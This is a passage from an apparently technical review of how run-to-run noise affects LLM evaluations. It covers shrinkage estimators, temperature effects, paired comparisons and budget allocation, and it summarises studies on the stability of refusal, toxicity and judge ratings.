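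### Why noise inflates the count

Each per-prompt mean is an unbiased estimate, so it may seem odd that the count of negative ones is biased. The reason is that noise spreads the estimates out. Their variance is τ² + σ²/K, which gives a standard deviation of 0.24 with five runs, compared with 0.10 for the true means. The threshold lies two standard deviations below the average of the true means but only 0.8 below the average of the estimates. The expected share of flagged prompts is

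Φ(−0.2 / √(0.01 + 0.25/K))

The share of prompts with an average score below zero is 35% with one run, 21% with five, 8% with 25 and 4% with 100, compared with a true share of 2.3%. Far more prompts have true scores just above zero than just below it, so noise moves far more prompts below zero than above it.

Noise moves the flagged share towards one half, whether most prompts are truly negative or truly positive. If the true means were centred on −0.2, 97.7% of the prompts would be truly negative, but an evaluator with five runs would flag only 79%. Adding more prompts would shrink the error bar without correcting this bias. With 100,000 prompts and five runs of each, the evaluator would still flag 79%.

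Counts from different evaluations are therefore hard to compare. Suppose two models have identical true means on every prompt, but the second varies less between runs, with σ = 0.25. With five runs each, the evaluator flags 21% of the prompts for the first model and 9% for the second. The second looks far less negative, even though its true means are the same. Two teams testing the same model could see a similar difference if one used five runs and the other used 25.

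### Flagged prompts look milder when rerun

The 207 prompts flagged after five runs have an average score of −0.14. If the evaluator ran them another five times with the same model, their average would be about +0.14, and only 28% would be negative again. This is regression to the mean. The evaluator selected these prompts for their low scores, and many scored low by chance.

Run-to-run noise can make a useless fix look effective. A developer who rewrites a chatbot's instructions, reruns only the flagged prompts and finds most of them positive would have seen the same improvement without the rewrite. A fair test reruns those prompts with both the old and the new instructions. Likewise, an evaluator who wants to confirm a flag should judge it only on fresh runs.

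Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each prompt's average towards the average of all prompts. For normally distributed scores, the best estimate is

overall mean + B × (prompt's average − overall mean), with B = τ² / (τ² + σ²/K)

With five runs, B = 0.01 / 0.06, or one sixth. A prompt that averaged −0.14 is 0.34 below the overall mean of 0.2, so its shrunken estimate is 0.2 − 0.34/6, or about +0.14, which is what the rerun would show. With 100 runs, B rises to 0.8 and the estimate depends mostly on the prompt's own scores. Across all prompts, shrinkage after five runs reduces the typical error of a per-prompt mean from 0.22 to 0.09.

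The same idea works for rates. *DIAG* (2026), a method for training models on mathematics, estimates how often each topic yields a usable training example as

(successes + κ × overall rate) / (attempts + κ)

where κ sets the strength of the shrinkage. For toxicity, suppose that 4% of all answers are toxic and κ is 20. A prompt with two toxic answers in five gets an estimate of 11% instead of 40%, while one with 40 toxic answers in 100 gets 34%. The strength matters, because heavy shrinkage can hide real differences. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares three such estimators of a prompt's success rate with the raw average. Its own had the lowest error and improved on the raw average over a wider range of strengths than the other two.

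Counting the shrunken means that fall below the threshold still gives too low a count, because shrunken means vary less than the true means. With five runs, a prompt would need an average below −1.0 to be flagged, which the scale does not allow. With 100 runs, the evaluator would flag about 13 prompts instead of 23. Adding up each prompt's probability of having a negative true mean gives a better estimate. For the prompt that averaged −0.14, this probability is about 6%. Over all 1,000 prompts, the probabilities add up to about 23, provided that the true means are close to normally distributed. If a few prompts are far worse than the rest, the normal model shrinks their estimates too far towards the overall mean.

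The evaluator also has to estimate τ², the between-prompt variance. The variance of the per-prompt means overestimates it because it includes σ²/K, so the evaluator subtracts that term. In the example, this gives 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.01. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that, in a comparison of two models with five answers to each of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, omitting this correction produced errors of about 70% in the between-prompt variance. Resampling to 2,000 problems did not help.

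### Lowering the temperature moves the variance

Miller advises against lowering the temperature because doing so changes the model's behaviour and may only move variance from within prompts to between them, where repeated runs cannot reduce it.

In his illustration, a model answers true-or-false questions with one token, and its success rates at temperature 1 are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly when a question's rate was above one half and always answers incorrectly otherwise. The within-prompt variance disappears, but the between-prompt variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. This equals the total variance of a single run at temperature 1, so the estimate is no more precise, and adding runs can no longer improve it. If the rates are instead spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, temperature zero also raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

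Wang found this pattern on CRUXEval, a test of code understanding. At temperature 0.8, most of the noise in comparisons between models came from differences between answers to the same question, while at 0.2 most of it came from differences between questions. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

For short answers, Miller proposes using the model's next-token probabilities. If the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.7, the evaluator records a score of 0.7 instead of sampling an answer and recording 0 or 1. This method removes the within-prompt variance. In the uniform example, it cuts the variance of the mean by two thirds, as much as unlimited runs would. The method requires access to the probabilities and works only if the model answers without first writing out its reasoning.

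The method doesn't work for long answers, because the exact mean sentiment of a paragraph is a sum over every paragraph the model could write, each weighted by its probability. Even ten plausible choices at each of 100 tokens make 10¹⁰⁰ paragraphs. The method can still help with scoring if a judge rates texts from 1 to 5 with a single token, since the evaluator can average the five ratings, weighted by the judge's probabilities. That removes the judge's randomness but not the variation between texts.

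### Comparing two models prompt by prompt

When two models answer the same prompts, the evaluator should subtract one model's mean from the other's on each prompt and then average the differences. Some prompts draw gloomy answers from nearly every model, and subtraction removes this shared effect. The variance of the average difference is

(variance for A + variance for B − 2 × covariance of their true per-prompt means) / N

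In Miller's example, where scores have no run-to-run noise and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, pairing reduces the variance by a third. Pairing requires no extra data because the evaluator already has the scores.

Pairing does not reduce the noise between runs, because the two models' answers to a given prompt are independent, so matching their runs by number doesn't help. Repetition and pairing remove different parts of the variance and work best together. Wang calculates that on HumanEval's 164 problems, two models with success rates near 50% must differ by 11 percentage points to reach the usual 5% significance level if the evaluator uses neither method. Using either one reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

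Wang measured the noise from sampling answers and the noise from sampling questions for more than 100,000 pairs of models and settings. The noise from answers was larger in most comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half of that due to the answers.

Zhou and colleagues seem to report the opposite. They calculated that even unlimited repetition can reduce the variance of one model's score by a factor of at most 1 + σ²/τ². The median of this limit across models was 1.34, so repetition could narrow a typical confidence interval by at most 14%. On average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so there was little run-to-run variation to average out.

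The two studies disagree mostly because Zhou and colleagues measured the scores of single models, which reflect all the variation in difficulty, while Wang measured paired differences, in which much of that variation cancels out. Zhou and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.3, whereas Wang found that sampling noise tended to dominate at temperatures of 0.7 to 1.

Both sets of figures come from tasks with right and wrong answers, so they should be checked before being applied to sentiment or toxicity scores. In the sentiment example above, the ceiling is 26 because the true means differ little and the answers vary a lot. Repetition therefore helps far more there than it does on Zhou and colleagues' programming problems.

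In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested whether further training had made a small reasoning model safer by giving the original and retrained versions the same 200 harmful prompts. They ran the evaluation twice with the same recorded settings, collecting one greedy answer per prompt each time. In one run, a version trained with GRPO gave unsafe answers 3.0 percentage points more often than the original, and in the other it gave them 5.5 points less often.

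They then sampled eight answers per prompt, and the difference was −0.2 points (95% interval −1.9 to +1.6). For their own training method, it was −5.5 points (95% interval −7.6 to −3.5). They calculated these intervals by resampling whole prompts and keeping all the answers from every model together, which preserves the pairing. Eight runs per prompt were enough to distinguish the two training methods, but eight runs of one prompt give little evidence about whether the answers to that prompt have become safer.

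### Dividing a fixed budget

If only the total number of runs is limited, running as many different prompts as possible once each gives the most precise benchmark mean. In the sentiment example, 5,000 runs give a standard error of 0.0072 when spread over 5,000 prompts, 0.0077 with 1,000 prompts and five runs each, and 0.016 with 50 prompts and 100 runs each. Messing found the same on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge. Running each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for more questions first and then for different wordings.

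New prompts often cost money to write and check, however. Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs per prompt as

√((σ² / τ²) × (cost of a prompt / cost of a run))

If a prompt costs as much as 100 runs, this gives about five runs on their programming benchmark and 50 in the sentiment example. The exact number is not critical. If problems on their benchmark actually cost ten times what an evaluator assumed when choosing five runs, the interval would be only 1.3% wider than with the best number of runs.

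Measuring the noise also requires some repetition. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs per problem, because a single run cannot separate σ² from τ². Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, prove a related result for a fixed list of tasks with several planned runs each. One run per task can estimate the overall average well but cannot show how accurate that estimate is, because the evaluator never sees whether a second run would agree.

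Using records of 880 programming tasks, they tested a method that takes one run of each task and a second run of 220 tasks chosen at random. For 15 of 16 model configurations, this gave narrower intervals than 1,100 runs drawn at random from the same records, with a median reduction of 31%. The method depends on runs of the same task mostly agreeing. On tasks where an AI agent had up to two attempts, it gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 comparisons.

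When an evaluator can give different prompts different numbers of runs, the best allocation depends on the goal. This applies, for example, to dividing 100 runs between a prompt with steady answers close to the threshold (σ = 0.2, margin 0.05) and one with variable answers far from it (σ = 0.8, margin 0.40).

| Goal | Runs in proportion to | Steady prompt near the threshold | Variable prompt far from it |
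|---|---|---|---|
| Most precise average of the two | σ | 20 | 80 |
| Equally precise mean for each | σ² | 6 | 94 |
| Equally reliable flag for each | σ²/Δ² | 80 | 20 |

The rule for the average is called Neyman allocation. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, adapted it to the usual case where σ is unknown beforehand. Their method first runs every task a few times, estimates each task's variance and divides the remaining runs accordingly. A task that succeeds in all of these pilot runs would have an estimated variance of zero, so they shrink the estimates using the results from all the tasks.

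In tests on 107 combinations of model and benchmark, this method reduced the variance of the average by 13% with eight runs per task and 34% with 64, compared with giving every task the same number of runs. If the success rates had been known exactly, the reduction would have been about 60%. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) instead aims to minimise the largest error on any single item, which is closer to the second goal in the table. Neither method accounts for the threshold, so the thresholding methods in the previous section are better for an evaluator who needs reliable flags.

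### Rewording as another source of variation

Repeated runs of one prompt measure the model's response to that exact wording. A user who asks the same thing in other words may get answers whose scores have a different true mean. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) propose a method for deciding how many rewordings a benchmark needs. The evaluator tests one reference model on a large set of variants that preserve the meaning (100 in the paper) and treats the result as the truth. The evaluator then draws smaller random sets of variants to find the smallest size at which the mean and variance of the scores stay close enough to those of the full set. They suggest a tolerance of 0.01 with at least 90% probability.

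The number of variants needed differed between models and between benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many as the larger Llama-3.3-70B, so a number found by testing the smaller model first should be enough for the larger one.

An evaluator could apply the same method to repeated runs by collecting 100 runs of each prompt from a cheap model and checking how often smaller samples produce the same flags. However, repeating one wording and varying the wording estimate different averages. A hundred runs of one wording give a precise mean for that wording, while one run of each of a hundred wordings estimates the average over the ways people might ask.

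## Experiments that repeat the same prompt

The standard deviations in the sentiment examples so far were invented. Several research teams have measured how much real answers vary by sending models the same prompt many times. Most recorded whether the model refused a harmful request or answered a question correctly. Few measured toxicity, and hardly any measured sentiment.

### Refusals of harmful requests

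In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests from two public test sets. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). A language-model judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 answers.

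To find out how many answers are needed for a verdict, Larsen randomly drew a few of the 20 answers from Llama 3.1 8B and compared their most common label with the most common label among all 20. Larsen also did this separately at each temperature, using all five answers at that temperature as the reference.

| Answers drawn | All temperatures together | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
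| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 96.3% | reference | reference | reference | reference |
| 10 | 97.8% | | | | |

Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt for 95% reliability when temperatures are pooled, and more at high temperatures or for a stricter standard. Three is not a sound general rule, even for refusals. The tested answers are part of the reference they are compared with, which inflates agreement. If a model is equally likely to give either of two labels, a new answer matches the majority of 20 earlier ones half the time, but an answer drawn from those 20 matches it 59% of the time. With a reference of five answers, this rises to 69%. Pooling also mixes four temperatures that an operator would never use together, and the table shows how much the result depends on temperature.

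The percentages also depend on how many of the requests are easy. Llama's answers got the same label all 20 times for 68% of the requests, so all the disagreement comes from the other 32%. For those, a label based on one answer differs from the majority label about 23% of the time, and a label based on three answers differs about 15% of the time. A test with more borderline requests would therefore need more runs. Requests for copyrighted text were especially unstable, with fewer than 16 of the 20 answers sharing a label for 89% of them.

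A majority label also takes far fewer runs to settle than a mean near a threshold. Suppose a model complies with a request 10% of the time. The majority of three answers will be a refusal in 97% of cases. But if the operator flags any request with a compliance rate above 5%, the formula for the number of runs shows that about 100 are needed to keep the risk of missing this request to 5%.

The number of categories also affects how often labels differ between runs. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests received mixed labels. This fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4% when partial compliance was counted as refusal.

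*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o, on about 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024. Each model answered every prompt three times and then 100 times, at temperature zero. A judge labelled the answers, and any answer that was not both safe and coherent, including gibberish, counted as a failure. For every model, fewer prompts were free of failures after 100 runs than after three.

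Some of that drop is unavoidable. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of no failures in three runs, but less than a 1% chance of none in 100. The share of failure-free prompts is therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of runs. The average failure rate does not have this problem, and Broadwater reports that the estimates settle after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. For a single prompt, 50 runs still leave a lot of uncertainty, since five failures give a 95% Wilson interval from 4% to 21%.

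Raising the temperature had mixed effects on safety. In a preliminary test of one Gemma model, the failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main comparison, GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at 0.8, while the other three models changed little. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance at temperature 1.0 and suggests that the answers may simply have become less coherent.

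*Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), which tests whether models obey limits on revealing private information, shows especially clearly that averages can be steady while answers to the same prompt vary. Two models answered 1,000 prompts five times each at temperature 1.0. Llama-3.1-8B broke the limits in 11.7% of its answers and Qwen3-32B in 9.6%, both within 0.6 percentage points of their rates under greedy decoding. However, the five answers did not all get the same label for 24.8% of the prompts with Llama and 13.7% with Qwen. Llama therefore broke the limits at least once on at least 24.8% of the prompts, more than twice its average rate.

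### Toxicity scores

The most direct evidence on toxicity comes from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025), which tested two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, before and after fine-tuning (further training) on ordinary instructions and answers. The main test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. A trained classifier labelled whether each answer fulfilled the request, and the harmfulness score is the share of requests fulfilled.

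One study ran its whole benchmark five times on each model at temperature 0.7 and plotted the lowest and highest scores. The gap between them was generally wider for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. The paper warns that a model can look more or less safe depending on whether it got "lucky" in the evaluation.

The widest range reported in numbers, from 0.73 to 0.82, comes from five copies of Llama fine-tuned in the same way with different random seeds, not from repeated runs of one model. It therefore combines differences in training with differences in sampling. Sampling noise alone would typically spread five scores on 440 prompts over at most about 0.05. Differences between the copies probably account for some of the rest, although this was also the most extreme of many comparisons.

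Fraser and colleagues also used Perspective to score the toxicity of answers that fulfilled the hate-speech requests, again over five runs. After fine-tuning, Mistral's mean toxicity was around 0.3, but some answers scored far higher. A rule that flags only means above 0.5 would have missed them. Llama fulfilled more requests as fine-tuning continued, but the mean toxicity of those answers changed little.

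One prompt was a request for the meanest possible message to Chinese and other Asian students. In one run, a fine-tuned Llama rebuked the user and refused. In another, the same model wrote that such students were a threat to the nation. Perspective scored the refusal 0.55 and the attack 0.65. The usual threshold of 0.5 would have flagged both as toxic, although the refusal classifier distinguished them.

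These results show that toxicity varies between runs, but not how many runs a prompt needs. The distributions combine many prompts, but the formula needs the standard deviation for a single prompt. Because refusals are left out, each run also averages over a slightly different set of prompts. Many toxicity evaluations still don't repeat prompts. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled one 20-token continuation per prompt from the smallest GPT-2 model and counted Perspective scores of 0.5 or more as unsafe.

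None of these studies tested how often a flag based on a few sentiment or toxicity scores matches a flag based on many. Until someone does, evaluators need to estimate σ from a pilot with the prompts, model and scorer they plan to use.

### Creativity and word associations

Studies of other graded scores give some idea of what such a pilot might find. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They worded the instructions in ten ways and collected 100 answers to each wording from each model, 12,000 in total, using each provider's default settings. An automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and a program counted them. The variation divided up as follows.

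| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Wording of the prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular pairings of model and wording | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs of the same model and prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Someone testing a single model can leave out the first row. Repeated runs then account for about 18% of the remaining variation in originality and 69% of the remaining variation in the number of ideas, even though both were measured on the same answers. An estimate of σ for one score is therefore a poor guide to σ for another, even with the same model and prompts.

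The equivalent figure for sentiment is probably higher than the originality figure. Each answer contained about 48 ideas on average, and its originality score was the mean of their scores, so much of the randomness averaged out within the answer. This does not happen in a short reply with one sentiment score. The wording effect also depends on the prompts the researchers chose, some of which they wrote to encourage original ideas.

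Using too few runs can bias some statistics as well as make them noisy. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked models to list four associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". A second model sorted the associations into categories, such as emotional or social, and the researchers measured how well the share in each category correlated with human responses across the nouns. They ran one of the models, Gemma-3-4B, 100 times at its default temperature. The correlation was 0.322 when they used all 100 runs, but averaged 0.309 when they used random sets of ten.

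Noise in the per-word averages is unrelated to the human responses, so it lowers the correlation even when each word's average is unbiased. Counts of flagged prompts are biased for a similar reason, as the previous section explained. The correlation's bias of 0.013 is small compared with the gap to human agreement, which was above 0.9. Chlapanis and colleagues expect the bias to be roughly constant across models, which would leave rankings unchanged. But they measured it on only one model, and the correlation should fall more for a model with more variable answers.

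### Right-or-wrong questions

Repeated runs of ordinary benchmarks provide far more data than the toxicity studies, and mainly show how run-to-run noise affects rankings and averages. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 105 mathematics problems, three times each, at temperature 0.7. They used English and Spanish versions, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and checked the answers by hand. GPT-4-family models changed their answers between runs on about 35% of the problems, and Grok-4 on about 10%.

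In 10 of 12 cases, the ranking from a single run ordered at least one pair of models differently from the ranking based on all three runs. Eight models form 28 pairs, and one swap between two nearly equal models is enough to count as a difference. As in Larsen's study, the three-run ranking also includes the single run being compared with it. Using three runs instead of one did not change any verdict on statistical significance.

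Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues recommend two runs as a default because using two runs removed about 83% of the ranking changes. The standard error fell by only 5% from one run to three, but it would have fallen by 42% if it had reflected only noise between runs. It probably also includes differences between problems, which repetition cannot reduce.

In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) collected 50 answers per question from four open models at temperature 0.7, using benchmarks for general knowledge, school mathematics, instruction-following and reasoning about stories. Greedy decoding sometimes gave a noticeably different score from the average of the sampled answers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% with greedy decoding and 29.0% with sampling on the story benchmark, but 74.5% with greedy decoding and 71.1% with sampling on instruction-following. A greedy score can therefore underestimate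 or overestimate the sampled average, although Song and colleagues found that greedy decoding did better than sampling on most of their tasks.

The gap between the best and worst single runs ranged from 1.3 to 18.6 percentage points. The largest gap, for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,319 school mathematics questions, is suspiciously wide. If the answers were independent, 50 runs at that accuracy would typically span no more than about 4 points. Something other than ordinary sampling, such as a faulty run, probably contributed. An evaluator who sees such a gap should look for the cause before averaging the runs.

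Their standard errors imply that 50 runs reduced the variance of the benchmark score by a factor of about 1.2 to 4 compared with a single run, depending on the model and benchmark. In Zhou and colleagues' programming study, at temperature 0.3, the most that repetition could reduce the variance was a factor of between 1.05 and 1.71. Differences in temperature and task could both explain the contrast. Many questions in Zhang and colleagues' harder benchmarks had success rates far from both 0 and 1, where repeated runs are most useful.

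Repeated runs can also reveal mistakes in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues looked for mathematics questions that Llama 3.1 70B almost always got wrong while giving consistent answers. They found 18, and a manual check showed that eight had incorrect reference answers or ambiguous wording. An answer that a model gives consistently may therefore be right even when it is scored as wrong.

### Temperature zero

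Hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature zero and a fixed random seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15% between the best and worst runs.

They counted how often all ten runs produced the same final answer and how often all ten produced exactly the same text. These are some of the results for GPT-4o when the prompt included a few worked examples.

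| Task | Same final answer in all ten runs | Identical text in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 99.6% | 46.0% |
| Humorous changes to names | 95.2% | 0% |
| European history | 81.2% | 9.1% |
| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0% |

For sentiment and toxicity, the last column may be more relevant. A multiple-choice score depends only on the chosen option, while changes in wording can affect a sentiment score because it depends on the whole text. Atil and colleagues also found that longer outputs tended to vary more, which suggests that free-form answers would be less stable than short ones.

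Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, reached a more reassuring result for very short answers. They tested six models on two benchmarks of questions about compass directions, such as which way a person faces when watching the sunset. One benchmark had 100 questions and the other 5,760, and they repeated each up to 30 times. They then calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range where the average of a second, equally large set of repeats should fall. With temperature zero and a fixed seed, they rarely needed more than three repeats to make this interval narrower than 0.01. The interval is for the average over the whole benchmark, not for any one prompt.

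The variation comes mostly from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a total. For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model performs a vast number of such additions for every token. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

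The order of additions can change because providers process requests from many users in batches for speed. The size and contents of a batch depend on who else is using the service. Atil and colleagues suspected batching and related optimisations but could not inspect the commercial systems. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own hardware without these optimisations, the results were deterministic. Blackwell and colleagues also got identical results from the one model they ran locally with a fixed seed.

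More recent tests also found that greedy decoding can give different answers to the same prompt. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that only 12% to 58% of greedy answers were identical when repeated, and that 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed. These differences arose because different batches changed the order in which numbers were added. Larsen compared five greedy answers to each harmful request and found that all five were identical for 73.4% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. Some of the changes in Larsen's labels at temperature zero came from the judge, which occasionally gave identical texts different labels.

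Repeating a prompt at temperature zero measures how sensitive the answer is to rounding and server conditions, not the variation users see at ordinary temperatures. Miller argues that lowering the temperature can also change the average. The provider can affect scores too. Blackwell and colleagues ran the same version of GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's, at temperature zero with the same seed. The average scores were 0.833 and 0.840, a small difference that chance would not easily explain (p = 0.013).

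## Experiments that score the same text repeatedly

In these experiments, researchers ask a language model to rate the same text several times. A run here is one rating, and because the text doesn't change, all the variation between runs comes from the scorer.

### Sentiment ratings of reviews and comments

Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Model Uncertainty and Variability in LLM-Based Sentiment Analysis*, asked GPT-4o to rate one restaurant review 100 times on a continuous scale from 0 (entirely negative) to 1 (entirely positive). The ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the same review would count as negative in some runs and positive in others. Their description of the case study includes the prompt but not the temperature, so another evaluator could not repeat it exactly. Scores in that range have a standard deviation of at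 most 0.15, so the average of 25 ratings would have a standard error of at most 0.03.

In separate requests, they also asked another model, Mixtral 8x22B, to give every review of one restaurant a score from 0 to 1 and a label of positive, neutral or negative. Some reviews labelled negative had fairly high scores, and some labelled positive had low ones. Because the two requests were worded differently, this comparison mixes random variation with the effect of wording. Averaging more scores would remove only the random part, so a flag based on labels and a flag based on a score threshold could still disagree.

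Ratings were much steadier in a larger test by Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*. They gave GPT-4.1 comments that baseball fans had written in a survey and asked it to estimate, in whole points from 0 to 10, how each fan had rated the day. The model rated 11,020 comments three times. Any two runs gave the same rating for 87% of comments and ratings within one point for 99.9%. All three ratings were identical for 80.9%. This figure is lower than 87% because a comment rated 7, 7 and 8 doesn't count, even though one of its three pairs of ratings matches.

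Half the average squared difference between two ratings of the same text estimates the scorer's variance. Here the ratings differ by one point about 13% of the time, which gives a variance of about 0.065 and a standard deviation of 0.25 points, or 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two studies used different models and requests, and whole-number ratings also hide small shifts. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues used a single review as an illustration, while the baseball figures cover thousands of comments, many of them clear-cut.

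A one-point change in a comment's rating affects whether it is flagged only if the change crosses the cut-off. If an operator flags every comment rated 5 or below, a change from 8 to 9 makes no difference, but a change from 5 to 6 removes the flag. If the one-point changes were spread evenly over the ten gaps between neighbouring ratings, about 1.3% of comments, or 143 of the 11,020, would be flagged in one of two runs but not the other. The number would be higher if many ratings fell next to the cut-off.

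Hong and colleagues conclude that a single run is enough. That is reasonable for tracking averages, but not for deciding about a comment whose rating is next to the cut-off. The operator could limit the extra runs by rerating only comments rated 5 or 6, since the others would rarely cross the cut-off.

### Similar totals, different lists

Two runs can flag almost the same number of texts without flagging the same ones. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide which of 1,131 research records to read in full. They ran the procedure twice with the same instructions and default settings.

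| | Second run kept it | Second run dropped it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run kept it | 454 | 39 | 493 |
| First run dropped it | 55 | 583 | 638 |
| Total | 509 | 622 | 1,131 |

The two runs agreed on 91.7% of the records and disagreed on the other 94. The numbers of records they kept differ by only 16 because most of the disagreements cancel out. Of the 548 records that at least one run kept, 17% were kept by only one.

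The same thing happened with the 316 records that a full reading confirmed belonged in the review. The first run kept 261 of them and the second kept 262, but 29 were kept in only one run. Runs like these would give an evaluator nearly the same number of flagged texts but different lists of texts to remove or investigate.

Keeping every record that either run selected would have saved 276 of the 316 but required reading 548 records in full. More runs could only lengthen that list, so this rule suits cases where a missed text is much worse than a false alarm. The model was still more consistent than the people doing the same job. The lead reviewer and a team of four student assistants agreed on 72.8% of the records.

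### Repeated ratings of toxic and unsafe text

There is less direct evidence on toxicity. *Hate Personified* (2024) had an older model, FlanT5-XXL, label each text in a hate-speech test 100 times, with a temperature drawn at random between 0 and 2 each time. With the basic instructions, the model labelled 56.0% of texts as hateful on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. As in the screening study, a steady share does not show whether the same texts were labelled hateful each time.

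The random seed also matters in such tests. *Benchmarking LLMs in Political Content Text-Annotation* (2024) repeated its labelling of toxic political messages at the original settings and at temperatures of 0.25 and 1.00, using the same seed throughout. Reusing a seed at the same settings tests whether someone else can reproduce the labels, but it can understate how much independent ratings vary.

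Messing measured the repeat variance of safety verdicts, including verdicts on hate speech. It ranged from 0.001 for answers giving specialised advice to 0.033 for answers about sex crimes. For yes-or-no verdicts, the chance that two ratings disagree is twice the variance, or about 0.2% and 6.6% in these cases. An evaluator who measured scorer noise on one type of content could therefore badly misjudge it on another.

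*AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) reports that a model built for content moderation can also give slightly different results when run repeatedly on the same transcript. The researchers therefore ran the model several times. They counted a conversation as flagged if any part of it triggered any category of harm, so a small change in any one of many scores could change the verdict.

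*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, has a similar weakness because a submission passes only if every relevant item in its marking scheme passes. If each of 20 items had an independent 1% chance of receiving a different rating when scored again, at least one rating would change 18% of the time.

### Whether 50 runs are enough

Some researchers have tried to find how many runs it takes for a score to settle. Hirschenberger, Segal and Ben Zion (2026), in *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score photographs of lecture boards from 1 to 10 for readability, organisation and visual elements. The model scored one photograph 5,000 times. For visual elements, it gave a 9 in 66 runs, an 8 in 3,041 and a 7 in 1,893, for a mean of 7.63 and a standard deviation of 0.51.

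They then drew random subsets of these scores and found that the spread of the averages shrank roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of runs. The curve looked nearly flat after about 50 runs, so they concluded that 50 were enough for a stable mean.

A curve of this shape has no natural stopping point. It falls steeply at first and then more slowly, and where it seems to flatten depends on how the graph is drawn. The standard error for visual elements is 0.23 with five runs, 0.07 with 50, 0.04 with 200 and 0.007 with 5,000. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the error, whether from five to 20 or from 50 to 200.

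The number of runs needed depends on how close the cut-off is to the average rating. With a cut-off of 7, one run would be enough, because no rating was below 7. Keeping the risk of the average falling on the wrong side to 5% would take about 39 runs with a cut-off of 7.5 and about 580 with a cut-off of 7.6. With 50 runs and a cut-off of 7.6, the risk would be nearly a third.

Hirschenberger and colleagues also chose a high-quality board for this test, and scores for other boards can vary more. In an earlier trial with a simpler request and 500 runs per photograph, the standard deviation was 0.48 for a board that averaged 7.3 and 0.75 for one that averaged 4.2. The lower-scoring board would need about two and a half times as many runs for the same margin of error.

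Margins also matter when an evaluator ranks models. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, had GPT-4o mini rate 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

Many studies report a reliability coefficient instead of a standard deviation. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is roughly the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between texts. For the average of m ratings, it rises to

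mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

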